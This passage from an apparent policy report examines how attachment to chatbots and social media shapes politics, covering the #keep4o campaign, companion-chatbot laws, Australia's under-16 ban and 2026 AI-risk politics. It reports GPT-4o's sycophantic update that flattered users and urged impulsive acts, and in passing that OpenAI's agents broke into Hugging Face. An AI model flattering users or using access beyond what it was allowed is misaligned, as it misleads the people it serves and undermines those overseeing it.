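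Nickerson assigned the appeals to households at random, so the similarity between housemates can't explain the result. It is strong evidence that one person's decision to vote affects another's. Shared dinners are an obvious occasion for this influence, and the French participants had fewer of them. But Nickerson studied only housemates in low-turnout elections, and he tested the effect of adding a political message to an existing relationship, not the effect of people seeing each other less.

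More conversation doesn't always mean more political participation, either. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz found that Americans who often discussed politics with people they disagreed with were less likely to participate, partly because they wanted to avoid conflict. Her survey evidence is weaker than Nickerson's on cause and effect, but it suggests that losing some conversations might not reduce a person's political participation and could even increase it. This runs against de Alencar's argument that democracy suffers when people lose practice at disagreeing.

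An example with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose that each year acquaintances invite 20% of adults to a public meeting and half of those invited go, so 10% of adults attend. If chatbot use reduces regular users' contacts with other people, and therefore their invitations, by a tenth, 9% of regular users attend instead of 10%. If a quarter of adults are regular users, national attendance falls from 10% to 9.75%. The loss could grow, since people who stop attending also stop inviting others. It could also be smaller, if chatbots mostly replace contacts that rarely lead to invitations, such as asking a friend for a recipe.

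The longer history of conversation suggests that this mechanism may have a limited effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words they spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, a decline that chatbots can't have caused. Yet turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections was the highest for a midterm in about a century, which suggests that less talk doesn't reliably mean less voting. Voters had strong feelings about that election, which may have outweighed any loss of habit. Strong feelings might not do the same for smaller activities that depend on a personal invitation, such as a local meeting about an AI bill.

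Chatbots might also make some political conversations easier to start. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who faced a difficult conversation with someone they knew first either practised it with an AI or talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had practised were more likely to go through with the real conversation. Practice might also help with asking a neighbour to come to a meeting, which is usually less difficult but which many people dread.

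Researchers could test the missing step at little extra cost by repeating the ChatGPT trial in the weeks before an election. They could use public voting records to check whether participants voted, as Allcott and colleagues did for Facebook, and ask participants how many times they had been invited to a meeting. Leaving Facebook in 2018 gave people more time with family and friends, but neither Facebook trial found that leaving made people more politically active. That is a reason to expect a small effect for chatbots too, though giving up ChatGPT would interfere less with political activity because people rarely use it to organize, as they do Facebook.

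## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, and what AI users think of AI risk

In August 2025, users attached to the chatbot model GPT-4o got OpenAI to restore it within days of removing it. The company retired it six months later, and some users were still campaigning in October 2026. Attachment can evidently lead people to organize. It is less clear that attachment would lead them to organize against limits on AI, because these users were campaigning against an AI company and some of their demands resemble regulation.

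### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for well over a year. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By 27 April the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

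OpenAI blames several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The new signal from users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and no pre-launch test measured flattery, so the company launched it, a decision it later called wrong.

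Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* reports that critics accuse OpenAI of deliberately tuning the model for engagement, which the company denies. By OpenAI's account, the approval of ordinary users was enough to get a flattering model released, so nobody had to tune it for engagement on purpose. But that version lasted only a few days, and people had been talking to earlier versions for nearly a year, so it can't by itself explain why they became attached.

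### The first removal lasted days

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some people complained that the change had broken the way they worked, and others that they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post describing GPT-4o's help with anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes. That Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return. He admitted that removing it suddenly had been a mistake and said people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for all paying users and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

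*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they reflect the most vocal users, who may have exaggerated their grief for an audience.

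Attachment doesn't seem to have turned complaints into political demands. Lai found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also talked about users' rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half made claims about rights. That group is very small, and people who say a company forced something on them might be expected to mention their rights. Still, the pattern is what reactance theory predicts, and it suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model provoked some of the protest.

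### The second removal was permanent

In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched them from GPT-4o to another model when they raised emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. Users petitioned against the switching, but OpenAI kept it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more warmth and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected that fifteen days was not the notice Altman had promised. When Altman appeared on a live podcast the following week, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

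OpenAI did not say how many people 0.1% was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, since Platformer put weekly users at 700 million the previous August, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. The percentage also understates how popular the model was with people who could still use it. Free users could not select it, and ChatGPT switched paying users to GPT-5 by default. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

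The protests did not change OpenAI's mind. On 28 February, just over thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes. A Chinese article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), traces how the campaign's demands shrank. Users first asked OpenAI to return the model, then to stop substituting others for it, then to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that they could run it themselves. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the model. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and a separate one to publish the weights had 472.

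OpenAI may have given in to protesters in August but not in February because the first removal affected everyone at once, including people who used the model for work rather than companionship. By February, most of those work users had moved on. Keeping the model had also become legally riskier, because several families were suing OpenAI over deaths to which they alleged GPT-4o had contributed. The remaining users were presumably more attached on average than the August protesters, but there were fewer of them and they had less influence.

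### What the campaigners asked for

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the largest study of the campaign. It covers 61,846 posts on X in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 48% of the posts that were clear enough to classify made a specific demand. The table shows the share of those posts that made each main demand. A post could make up to three demands.

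| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | What it could mean for limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hold OpenAI accountable, for example by making it explain changes | 46% | Compatible with regulation |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% | Opposed to withdrawing a model |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, including through safety measures | 21% | Opposed to some safety rules |
| Let users choose their model | 20% | Opposed to forced replacement |
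| Stop stigmatizing users and their relationships with AI | 13% | Unclear |
| Recognize the rights or welfare of users, AI or both | 12% | Unclear |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% | Compatible with regulation |
| Preserve the model or publish its weights | 4% | Opposed to controls on open models |

The most common demand was for more control over an AI company. A law requiring companies to disclose changes to their models and announce retirements in advance would meet much of what the campaigners wanted, and companies might well oppose it. These users defended one model and distrusted the company that made it, whereas if the attachment argument is right, we should expect users to be ready to defend AI.

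Even so, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to the model's behavior, some of which OpenAI had introduced to protect users in distress. The most common reason in these posts was that other models weren't as good. These users may therefore have been objecting mainly to worse conversations, and they might have resisted a safety measure less if it had kept the conversation pleasant.

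These percentages are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not yet tested how reliably it identified demands. The average account also posted about ten times, so a few committed people could have written a large share of the posts.

### A constituency against limits on AI?

Some researchers think users' attachment to AI models will make AI harder to govern. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o was removed in August and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts expressed attachment. Naito argues that once many users are attached to a system, changing it for safety reasons becomes politically or commercially costly, so developers and regulators have limited time to act. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites another researcher who considers it a safety concern in itself if a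 model can lead people to oppose its retirement.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" put the concern more bluntly in November 2025, writing, according to Wu, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." On this view, retiring GPT-4o was a safety measure, and its users had delayed it by about six months. The delay may have done harm. The Decoder reports that a support group for victims has compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. These cases don't show that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, because most ChatGPT users in that period were using it.

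Naito's posts show grief and anger, but they don't show whether attached people would accept a regulation. Later events also count against the idea that the time to act runs out. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February, while the most attached users were still protesting, after giving some notice and making its other models warmer. Attachment made the decision harder but didn't prevent it. A company that depended on a single companion app for all its revenue might have given in.

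Users' reactions would also depend on which limits a government proposes. A rule that forced a company to withdraw or alter a popular chatbot would take something from its users, who would know whom to blame. Most proposals aimed at AI risk would affect them much less, because safety tests for new models or a delay in training more powerful ones would not change existing chatbots. Someone who loved GPT-4o and resented GPT-5 might even welcome a slower pace of releases.

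Many more people might object to losing an AI companion than campaigned for GPT-4o. In Elon University's survey of May 2026, 24% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes, or about 6% of American adults online, said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Another 36% said they would not miss it at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. People who might lose a companion would be the small group here, and the general public, which benefits from AI safety, would be the large one.

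The campaign's opponent was OpenAI, but in a fight over regulation, an AI company and its attached users could be on the same side, and the company could reach all of them through its app. Other companies have used their apps to rally users against regulation, with mixed results. In July 2015 Uber changed its New York app to show the long waits that riders would supposedly face if Mayor Bill de Blasio capped the number of its cars. The city shelved the plan within days, though it adopted a cap in 2018. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its owner to sell it or face a ban. They flooded congressional offices with calls, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the House passed it the following week by 352 to 65. Many legislators took the calls as further evidence of the influence that worried them. An AI company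 might provoke the same reaction if it had its chatbots ask users to lobby against regulation.

### Campaigning for AI rights

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, published a broader warning less than two weeks after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argued that companies would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, whether or not it is. He worried most that many people would believe in its consciousness so firmly that they would campaign for AI rights, AI welfare and even AI citizenship. He wanted companies to avoid designing systems that claim to have feelings or seem to be people, and he called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous.

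If he is right, this could weaken a society's response to AI risk more than a dispute over one product would. Developers control AI systems partly by testing them, altering them and shutting them down. People who saw this as harming a conscious being would have a moral reason to oppose it, and a better replacement would not satisfy them.

Researchers who take AI welfare seriously reply that the possibility of consciousness is a reason to investigate it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024), argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should assess their systems for signs of consciousness and prepare policies. It does not claim that any existing system is conscious, and it warns that people could neglect AI systems that matter morally or waste care on ones that don't. Larissa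 Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that researches AI welfare, told TechCrunch that companies can study the subject and protect users from delusions at the same time. This seems the better position, because if researchers stopped investigating, people would still form opinions about whether chatbots are conscious, but with less evidence.

Some evidence supports Suleyman's prediction. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often attributed more conscious experience to it. One petition for GPT-4o, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), cited the decision by Anthropic, a rival company, to preserve the weights of its released models and interview them before retirement. It said that Anthropic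 had recognized users' bonds with models as "morally relevant".

But rights for AI were a minor part of the GPT-4o campaign. Wu's category for rights and welfare, which also includes the rights of human users, covers about 6% of the posts clear enough to classify. Attachment to a chatbot also doesn't necessarily lead people to think it is conscious. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app. Some were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient or should have rights.

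People who care about the welfare of AI may still want strict limits on it. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, asks representative samples of Americans about both. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that in 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect and 69% supported a ban on developing it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 71 + 69 − 100 = 40% held both views. The two views are consistent, since someone who thinks a sentient AI could suffer has an extra reason to oppose companies building one. A movement for AI welfare could therefore include people who want to slow AI development.

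### Do people who use AI more worry less?

Manoli and colleagues also surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week. Replika users viewed AI in general more positively, while ChatGPT users were more cautious. We would expect this difference if attachment to an AI companion makes people friendlier to AI than practical use does.

The comparison can't show that Replika changed anyone's mind. The researchers recruited some participants from online groups for fans of each product, and people who dislike AI rarely look for an AI companion. The Replika users were also about eight years older on average.

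An invented example shows how large a gap selection alone can produce between users and non-users. Suppose 50 of every 100 adults are comfortable with AI and 50 are wary of it. Of the comfortable adults, 40% take up an AI companion, compared with 10% of the wary ones, and using it changes nobody's opinion. Then 20 of the 25 users (80%) are comfortable with AI, compared with 30 of the 75 non-users (40%). A survey would find that users are twice as likely as non-users to be comfortable with AI, although the product had no effect.

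Selection could also hide an effect. If frightening conversations made some users abandon their companions, a survey of current users would miss the people whose worry had increased most. The research that Manoli and colleagues review suggests that bad experiences with one AI system lower people's opinions of others, as happens when they see a system make a mistake. They cite no equally direct evidence that affection for one chatbot spreads to AI in general.

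People who worry less about AI don't necessarily want less regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares American adults with about 1,000 AI experts, who presumably know and use the technology far more. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts differ from companion users in many ways, though, and neither figure is specifically about catastrophe.

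Changes over time suggest the same thing. The first AIMS survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the next two in 2023, when millions of people were using it. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more concerned about the welfare of AI and also felt more threatened by it. Each survey covered the country as a whole, so the rise in worry could have come from news coverage or from people who never used a chatbot. If using chatbots does reassure people, the effect was too small to stop overall worry from growing.

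Following the same people as their use of AI changes would give better evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then soon restored it for paying users only. Researchers who had surveyed heavy users in both the free and paying groups about AI regulation before the removal could have surveyed them again that autumn. Comparing how much each group's views changed would remove the effect of any fixed differences between the groups.

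An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could repeat the trial that paid Americans to give up ChatGPT and add a few questions about AI risk and AI laws. If attachment makes people less wary, those who give up ChatGPT should become more worried about AI and more willing to support laws on it, and the change should be largest among people who had used ChatGPT as a companion.

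## Laws on AI companions and children's social media

Governments have begun to regulate engagement-maximizing products. This should be particularly hard if the products weaken a society's ability to respond to danger, because so many people like them or rely on them. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, Australia's minimum age for social media accounts in December, California's companion law in January 2026 and China's rules on human-like AI services in July.

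New York and California took about 21 years to restrict social media feeds for children, but only about three years to pass laws on AI companions. However, most of the new rules protect children and require little of adults. Australia's rules have so far changed children's behavior much less than one would expect from the number of deleted accounts.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

In 2024, Australian parents' groups and newspapers campaigned for a higher minimum age on social media. Some campaigners were parents whose children had died after online bullying. In *The Anxious Generation*, published that March, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for teenagers' worsening mental health. The wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read the book and told him to do something about it. His plan for a state law pressured the federal government,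 and the federal parliament passed its own minimum-age law in November, about a week after receiving the bill.

Australian law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. According to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and allows fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

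eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said in *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age* (2025) that the minimum age law would give children a break from "powerful and persuasive design features built to keep them hooked". But the law doesn't change those features. Platforms can still rank posts for engagement, and children can still watch many videos without an account.

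Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Surveys show a much smaller change. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5% had still used at least one of these platforms in the previous four weeks. One child can have several accounts, including abandoned ones, so companies can delete millions of accounts without most children leaving.

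Few children needed a sophisticated workaround to keep their accounts. About half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age incorrectly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report, found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until the result was 16 or over.

Enforcement has been slow because eSafety has to prove in court that a company's failures are systemic. In July 2026 it told a Senate inquiry that it would probably lose such a case, since it could not force platforms to hand over key documents (Maguire 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). By October it had stronger powers and was preparing to sue over five services, but had not yet filed a case (Stanciuc 2026, *Social media ban*).

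Meta's own count of the accounts it had removed roughly doubled, from more than 750,000 in August to 1,536,000 in December. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports the December figure. The threat of a lawsuit may have contributed to the increase, though the total could include children who signed up again after losing an account.

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. They used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety does not count as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. American students who cut back on TikTok and Instagram together also moved much of that time to other apps. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media rose from 23% to 33%, so some children may have become more secretive. The survey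 had no comparison group outside Australia, and three months is too short to judge a law meant to change how children grow up.

A rights group called the Digital Freedom Project has challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it restricts young people's freedom of political communication. The trials give this argument some support, since adults who left Facebook knew less about the news. A law that gets teenagers off social media could therefore leave them less aware of public dangers, including AI risk, unless they get news elsewhere.

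### Why users don't leave by themselves

Some people use social media only because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call a product a trap if a person chooses to use it but would be better off if nobody did. In 2023, they tested for such a trap with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all American college students.

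Each student put a price on giving up the app for four weeks in three situations:

1. The student leaves alone.
2. The researchers also offer other participating students at the same university money to leave, and each decides separately.
3. One student, chosen at random, decides whether all participating students leave, including the student making the choice.

The researchers told students that a computer would draw a random offer and that the students' earlier answers would determine whether they received it. Exaggerating would not have earned them a higher payment.

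| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone: average payment users wanted | $55 | $47 |
| Others also asked to leave: average payment users wanted | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave: average amount users would pay for this | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for all participants to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone, but would have paid $24 to have everyone leave. For that user, leaving alone is therefore $79 (55 + 24) worse than leaving with everyone else. For Instagram, the difference is $53. The standard measure of a product's value uses only the amount users want for leaving alone, so it counts the harm of being left out as a benefit of the app.

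Users who wished the app didn't exist most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. Dislike of technology companies can't easily explain the results, because students valued navigation apps even when everyone would lose them.

The experiment probably overstates how many students are trapped. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused Instagram's version were less likely to want a world without the app. The students' answers also weren't entirely consistent, since 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to take a month off but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Perhaps they wanted a shared break more than a permanent ban. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that organizes shared breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the finding. Even so, a third of TikTok users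 is a large share.

Willpower doesn't help someone in this position much, because a person who quits the app alone is left out while their friends stay on it. A law can change what everyone does at once. So can an agreement among the parents in a school class, though it is harder to enforce and any family can break it.

Weak compliance is a serious problem in Australia for the same reason. Four in five children still use restricted platforms, so a child who obeys the law is more like the student who leaves alone than the one whose whole campus leaves. More encouragingly, expectations have begun to shift. The share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 23% to 17%. Publicity about the law could have caused some of this change, and the change may fade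 if children see that most of their friends are still online.

The experiment also counts against a simple version of the attachment argument. People can spend hours a day on a product and still want it taken away from everyone, so heavy use is a poor guide to whether they would oppose regulation. But in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad bans for adults make sense, partly because older people may feel less pressure to join social media and may use it more for information.

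AI companions probably aren't a trap of this kind. Conversations with a companion are usually private, so not having one doesn't exclude anyone from a group, and a user can quit without their friends quitting too. A weaker version of the trap could arise if many people spent their evenings with chatbots, because someone who quit would find fewer friends free to see them. But the main reason for laws on companions is to protect children and people who become dependent on them.

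### New York and California regulate companions

Deaths of teenagers made companion chatbots a political issue in the United States. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had had intense conversations with one of its characters for months. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Knox and colleagues write that chatbots allegedly helped cause such deaths. They also cite a report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children.

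New York passed its law in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November. Companies that offer AI companions must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

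Garcia supported California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires companies to have a suicide-prevention procedure and to tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also take measures against sexually explicit content and remind the child every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

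Neither law does much about engagement. An early version of SB 243 would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companions, saying it might amount to a complete ban.

Most people will rarely see the three-hour reminders. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants talked to ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day. The reminders may reach the heaviest users, but some deeply attached users already say their companion isn't sentient, so telling them it is AI may make little difference. A companion can also make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye after only a few minutes, before any reminder appears.

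There is little evidence yet about either law's effects. Companies don't have to send California their first annual reports on suicide prevention until July 2027. The clearest change so far came in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither state's law required this, and the company was facing several lawsuits at the time, so fear of jury verdicts may have influenced the decision more than the new laws did.

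Any stronger protection for children would depend on checking ages, which has gone badly in Australia. A Stanford report on a workshop with researchers and AI companies favours having the device check a user's age once, so that each app doesn't have to, but concedes that no trusted system exists to do this at scale (Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*). The participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy companies should let adults have with a companion.

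### China's rules on human-like AI

China has tried to regulate dependence on companions more directly. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies issued rules that took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction, according to Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The privacy association IAPP attributes them to concern about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among children and older adults.

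China's first draft rules, from December 2025, addressed "AI companion addiction", as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* calls it. They would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They would also have barred companies from designing companions to replace human contact or make users dependent, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The ban on obstruction would have outlawed many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the final rules limit how models behave and make providers liable for violations.

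After less than five months, it is too early to know whether the rules have reduced dependence. They are also weak evidence about public pressure, because Chinese agencies can regulate a product without winning an election or persuading a legislature, and the rules' stated aims include national security and the healthy development of the industry as well as users' rights. A government like this might act on AI risk, or ignore it, whether its citizens were worried or completely passive.

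### How much faster were the laws on companions?

New York and California are the best places to compare the two delays, because each passed a law on children's social media feeds before its law on companions. Both feed laws restrict algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. A reasonable starting point for mass adoption is when about half of American teenagers were using the product. The Pew Research Center found that 55% of online teenagers used social networking sites in late 2006, and Common Sense Media found that 52% of teenagers regularly used companions in spring 2025.

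| | Social media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Early popular product launches | 2003 (MySpace) | 2022 (Character.AI and ChatGPT) |
| About half of teenagers use it | Late 2006 | Spring 2025 |
| New York passes a law | June 2024 | May 2025 |
| California passes a law | September 2024 | October 2025 |
| Delay from launch | About 21 years | About 3 years |
| Delay from mass adoption | Nearly 18 years | Under 6 months |

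Other start dates make the contrast smaller. Social media in 2006 had no endless feed of videos on a phone, so it might be fairer to start counting around 2012, which still gives a delay of 12 years. AI companions are also older than Character.AI. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 and optimized it for long conversations, and its developers later said it had reached 660 million users. If the count starts with XiaoIce, China took 12 years to regulate companions.

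The laws also differ in how much they require. Limiting algorithmic feeds affects how a platform makes money, whereas companies can meet most of the American requirements on AI companions with a notice and a crisis procedure. Legislators may have acted faster on companions partly because they asked for less.

Deaths and lawsuits clearly helped, but they can't explain all the difference, because teenagers' deaths had drawn attention to social media years earlier. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material online. Her father became a prominent campaigner, yet Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023, nearly six years after her death. New York passed its companion law seven months after Garcia sued. The British law was far larger and harder to write, but by 2025 American legislators also had help that their predecessors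 lacked, from parents' groups, lawyers and sympathetic officials who had spent years fighting over social media and could apply the same arguments to chatbots.

This looks like some of the "cultural antibodies" that *Gradual Disempowerment* said societies had not yet developed. Defenses against one product seem to have given partial protection against the next. That is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, which holds that society is as unprepared for each new product as it was for the last.

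These laws don't settle whether society is adapting faster than the technology is changing. In the three years between the launch of Character.AI and the start of California's law, OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so companies had time to replace the product several times. For most adults, customs matter at least as much as laws, and customs about companions have yet to develop. The defenses a society develops against one product also help only against similar products. Legislators could treat companions as a repeat of social media, but they have no earlier experience of losing control of an AI system.

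### Visible victims and future dangers

These laws were unusually easy to support. The victims could be named and pictured, and their parents could testify. Children can't vote, so politicians who restricted their accounts lost few votes from the people directly affected. About two thirds of Australian parents were at least somewhat supportive. None of the laws takes a popular product away from adults.

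People respond more strongly to one particular victim than to a large number of victims. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and asked them to donate to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are even harder to picture, since nobody knows who they would be or whether the catastrophe will happen.

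Societies sometimes act before there are any victims. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, and less than a year later a group of European countries signed a protocol banning human cloning. But few companies wanted to clone people, so no powerful industry opposed the ban. Laws on frontier AI are a harder test of a society's ability to respond than laws on companions, because an AI catastrophe has no identified victims and some of the world's richest companies oppose them.

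## American politics of AI risk in 2026

In 2026, Americans had to decide what to do about frontier AI (the most capable models) while using AI more than ever. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that September. If engagement-maximizing products had left the public too contented or distracted to care about AI risk, there should have been little political activity over it that year.

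A warning about human extinction spread across social media in September, Democratic candidates attacked technology companies in their advertisements, and voters in dozens of places restricted data centers. Three states had passed laws on frontier AI by the end of July. Congress had passed none by early December, although polls suggested that most people wanted a federal law.

### How the warning spread

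Americans were uneasy about AI well before 2026. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. As in the AIMS surveys, concern rose while chatbot use spread. But Pew's question covers concerns of any kind, including job losses and homework, so it is a poor measure of how many people fear an AI catastrophe.

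That fear reached a mass audience in early September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. His reply drew 41 million views.

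Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years with little notice. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks people paid attention this time because of the year's events. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had announced a breakthrough in mathematics, so people outside the industry had begun to wonder whether they should care. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the finding from Africa that mobile phones increased protest only when people already had a grievance.

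X's ranking probably helped too. It favors posts that people are likely to reply to and repost, and an insider's accusation that his former employers are "gambling with our lives" is likely to get both. If so, a feed tuned for engagement helped spread one of the most widely seen warnings about AI risk.

It is hard to say how much this helped. One person can account for several views, and many of the viewers were outside the United States. Attention soon came through other channels as well. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, credit part of the surge to the heads of AI companies, who called for a slowdown in the following days. Newspapers also covered the story. A chronological feed might have carried the post a long way too.

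Social media is still a much more common source of political information than chatbots. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, of whom 53% said they were likely to use social media to learn about candidates and 15% an AI chatbot. Among voters under 35, the figures were 69% and 21%. Among all voters, news articles (68%) and conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%) ranked above both. If chatbots are reducing those conversations, as the trials in France and the United States suggest, they are reducing a source of political information that more voters expect to use than social media.

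### Few voters put AI first

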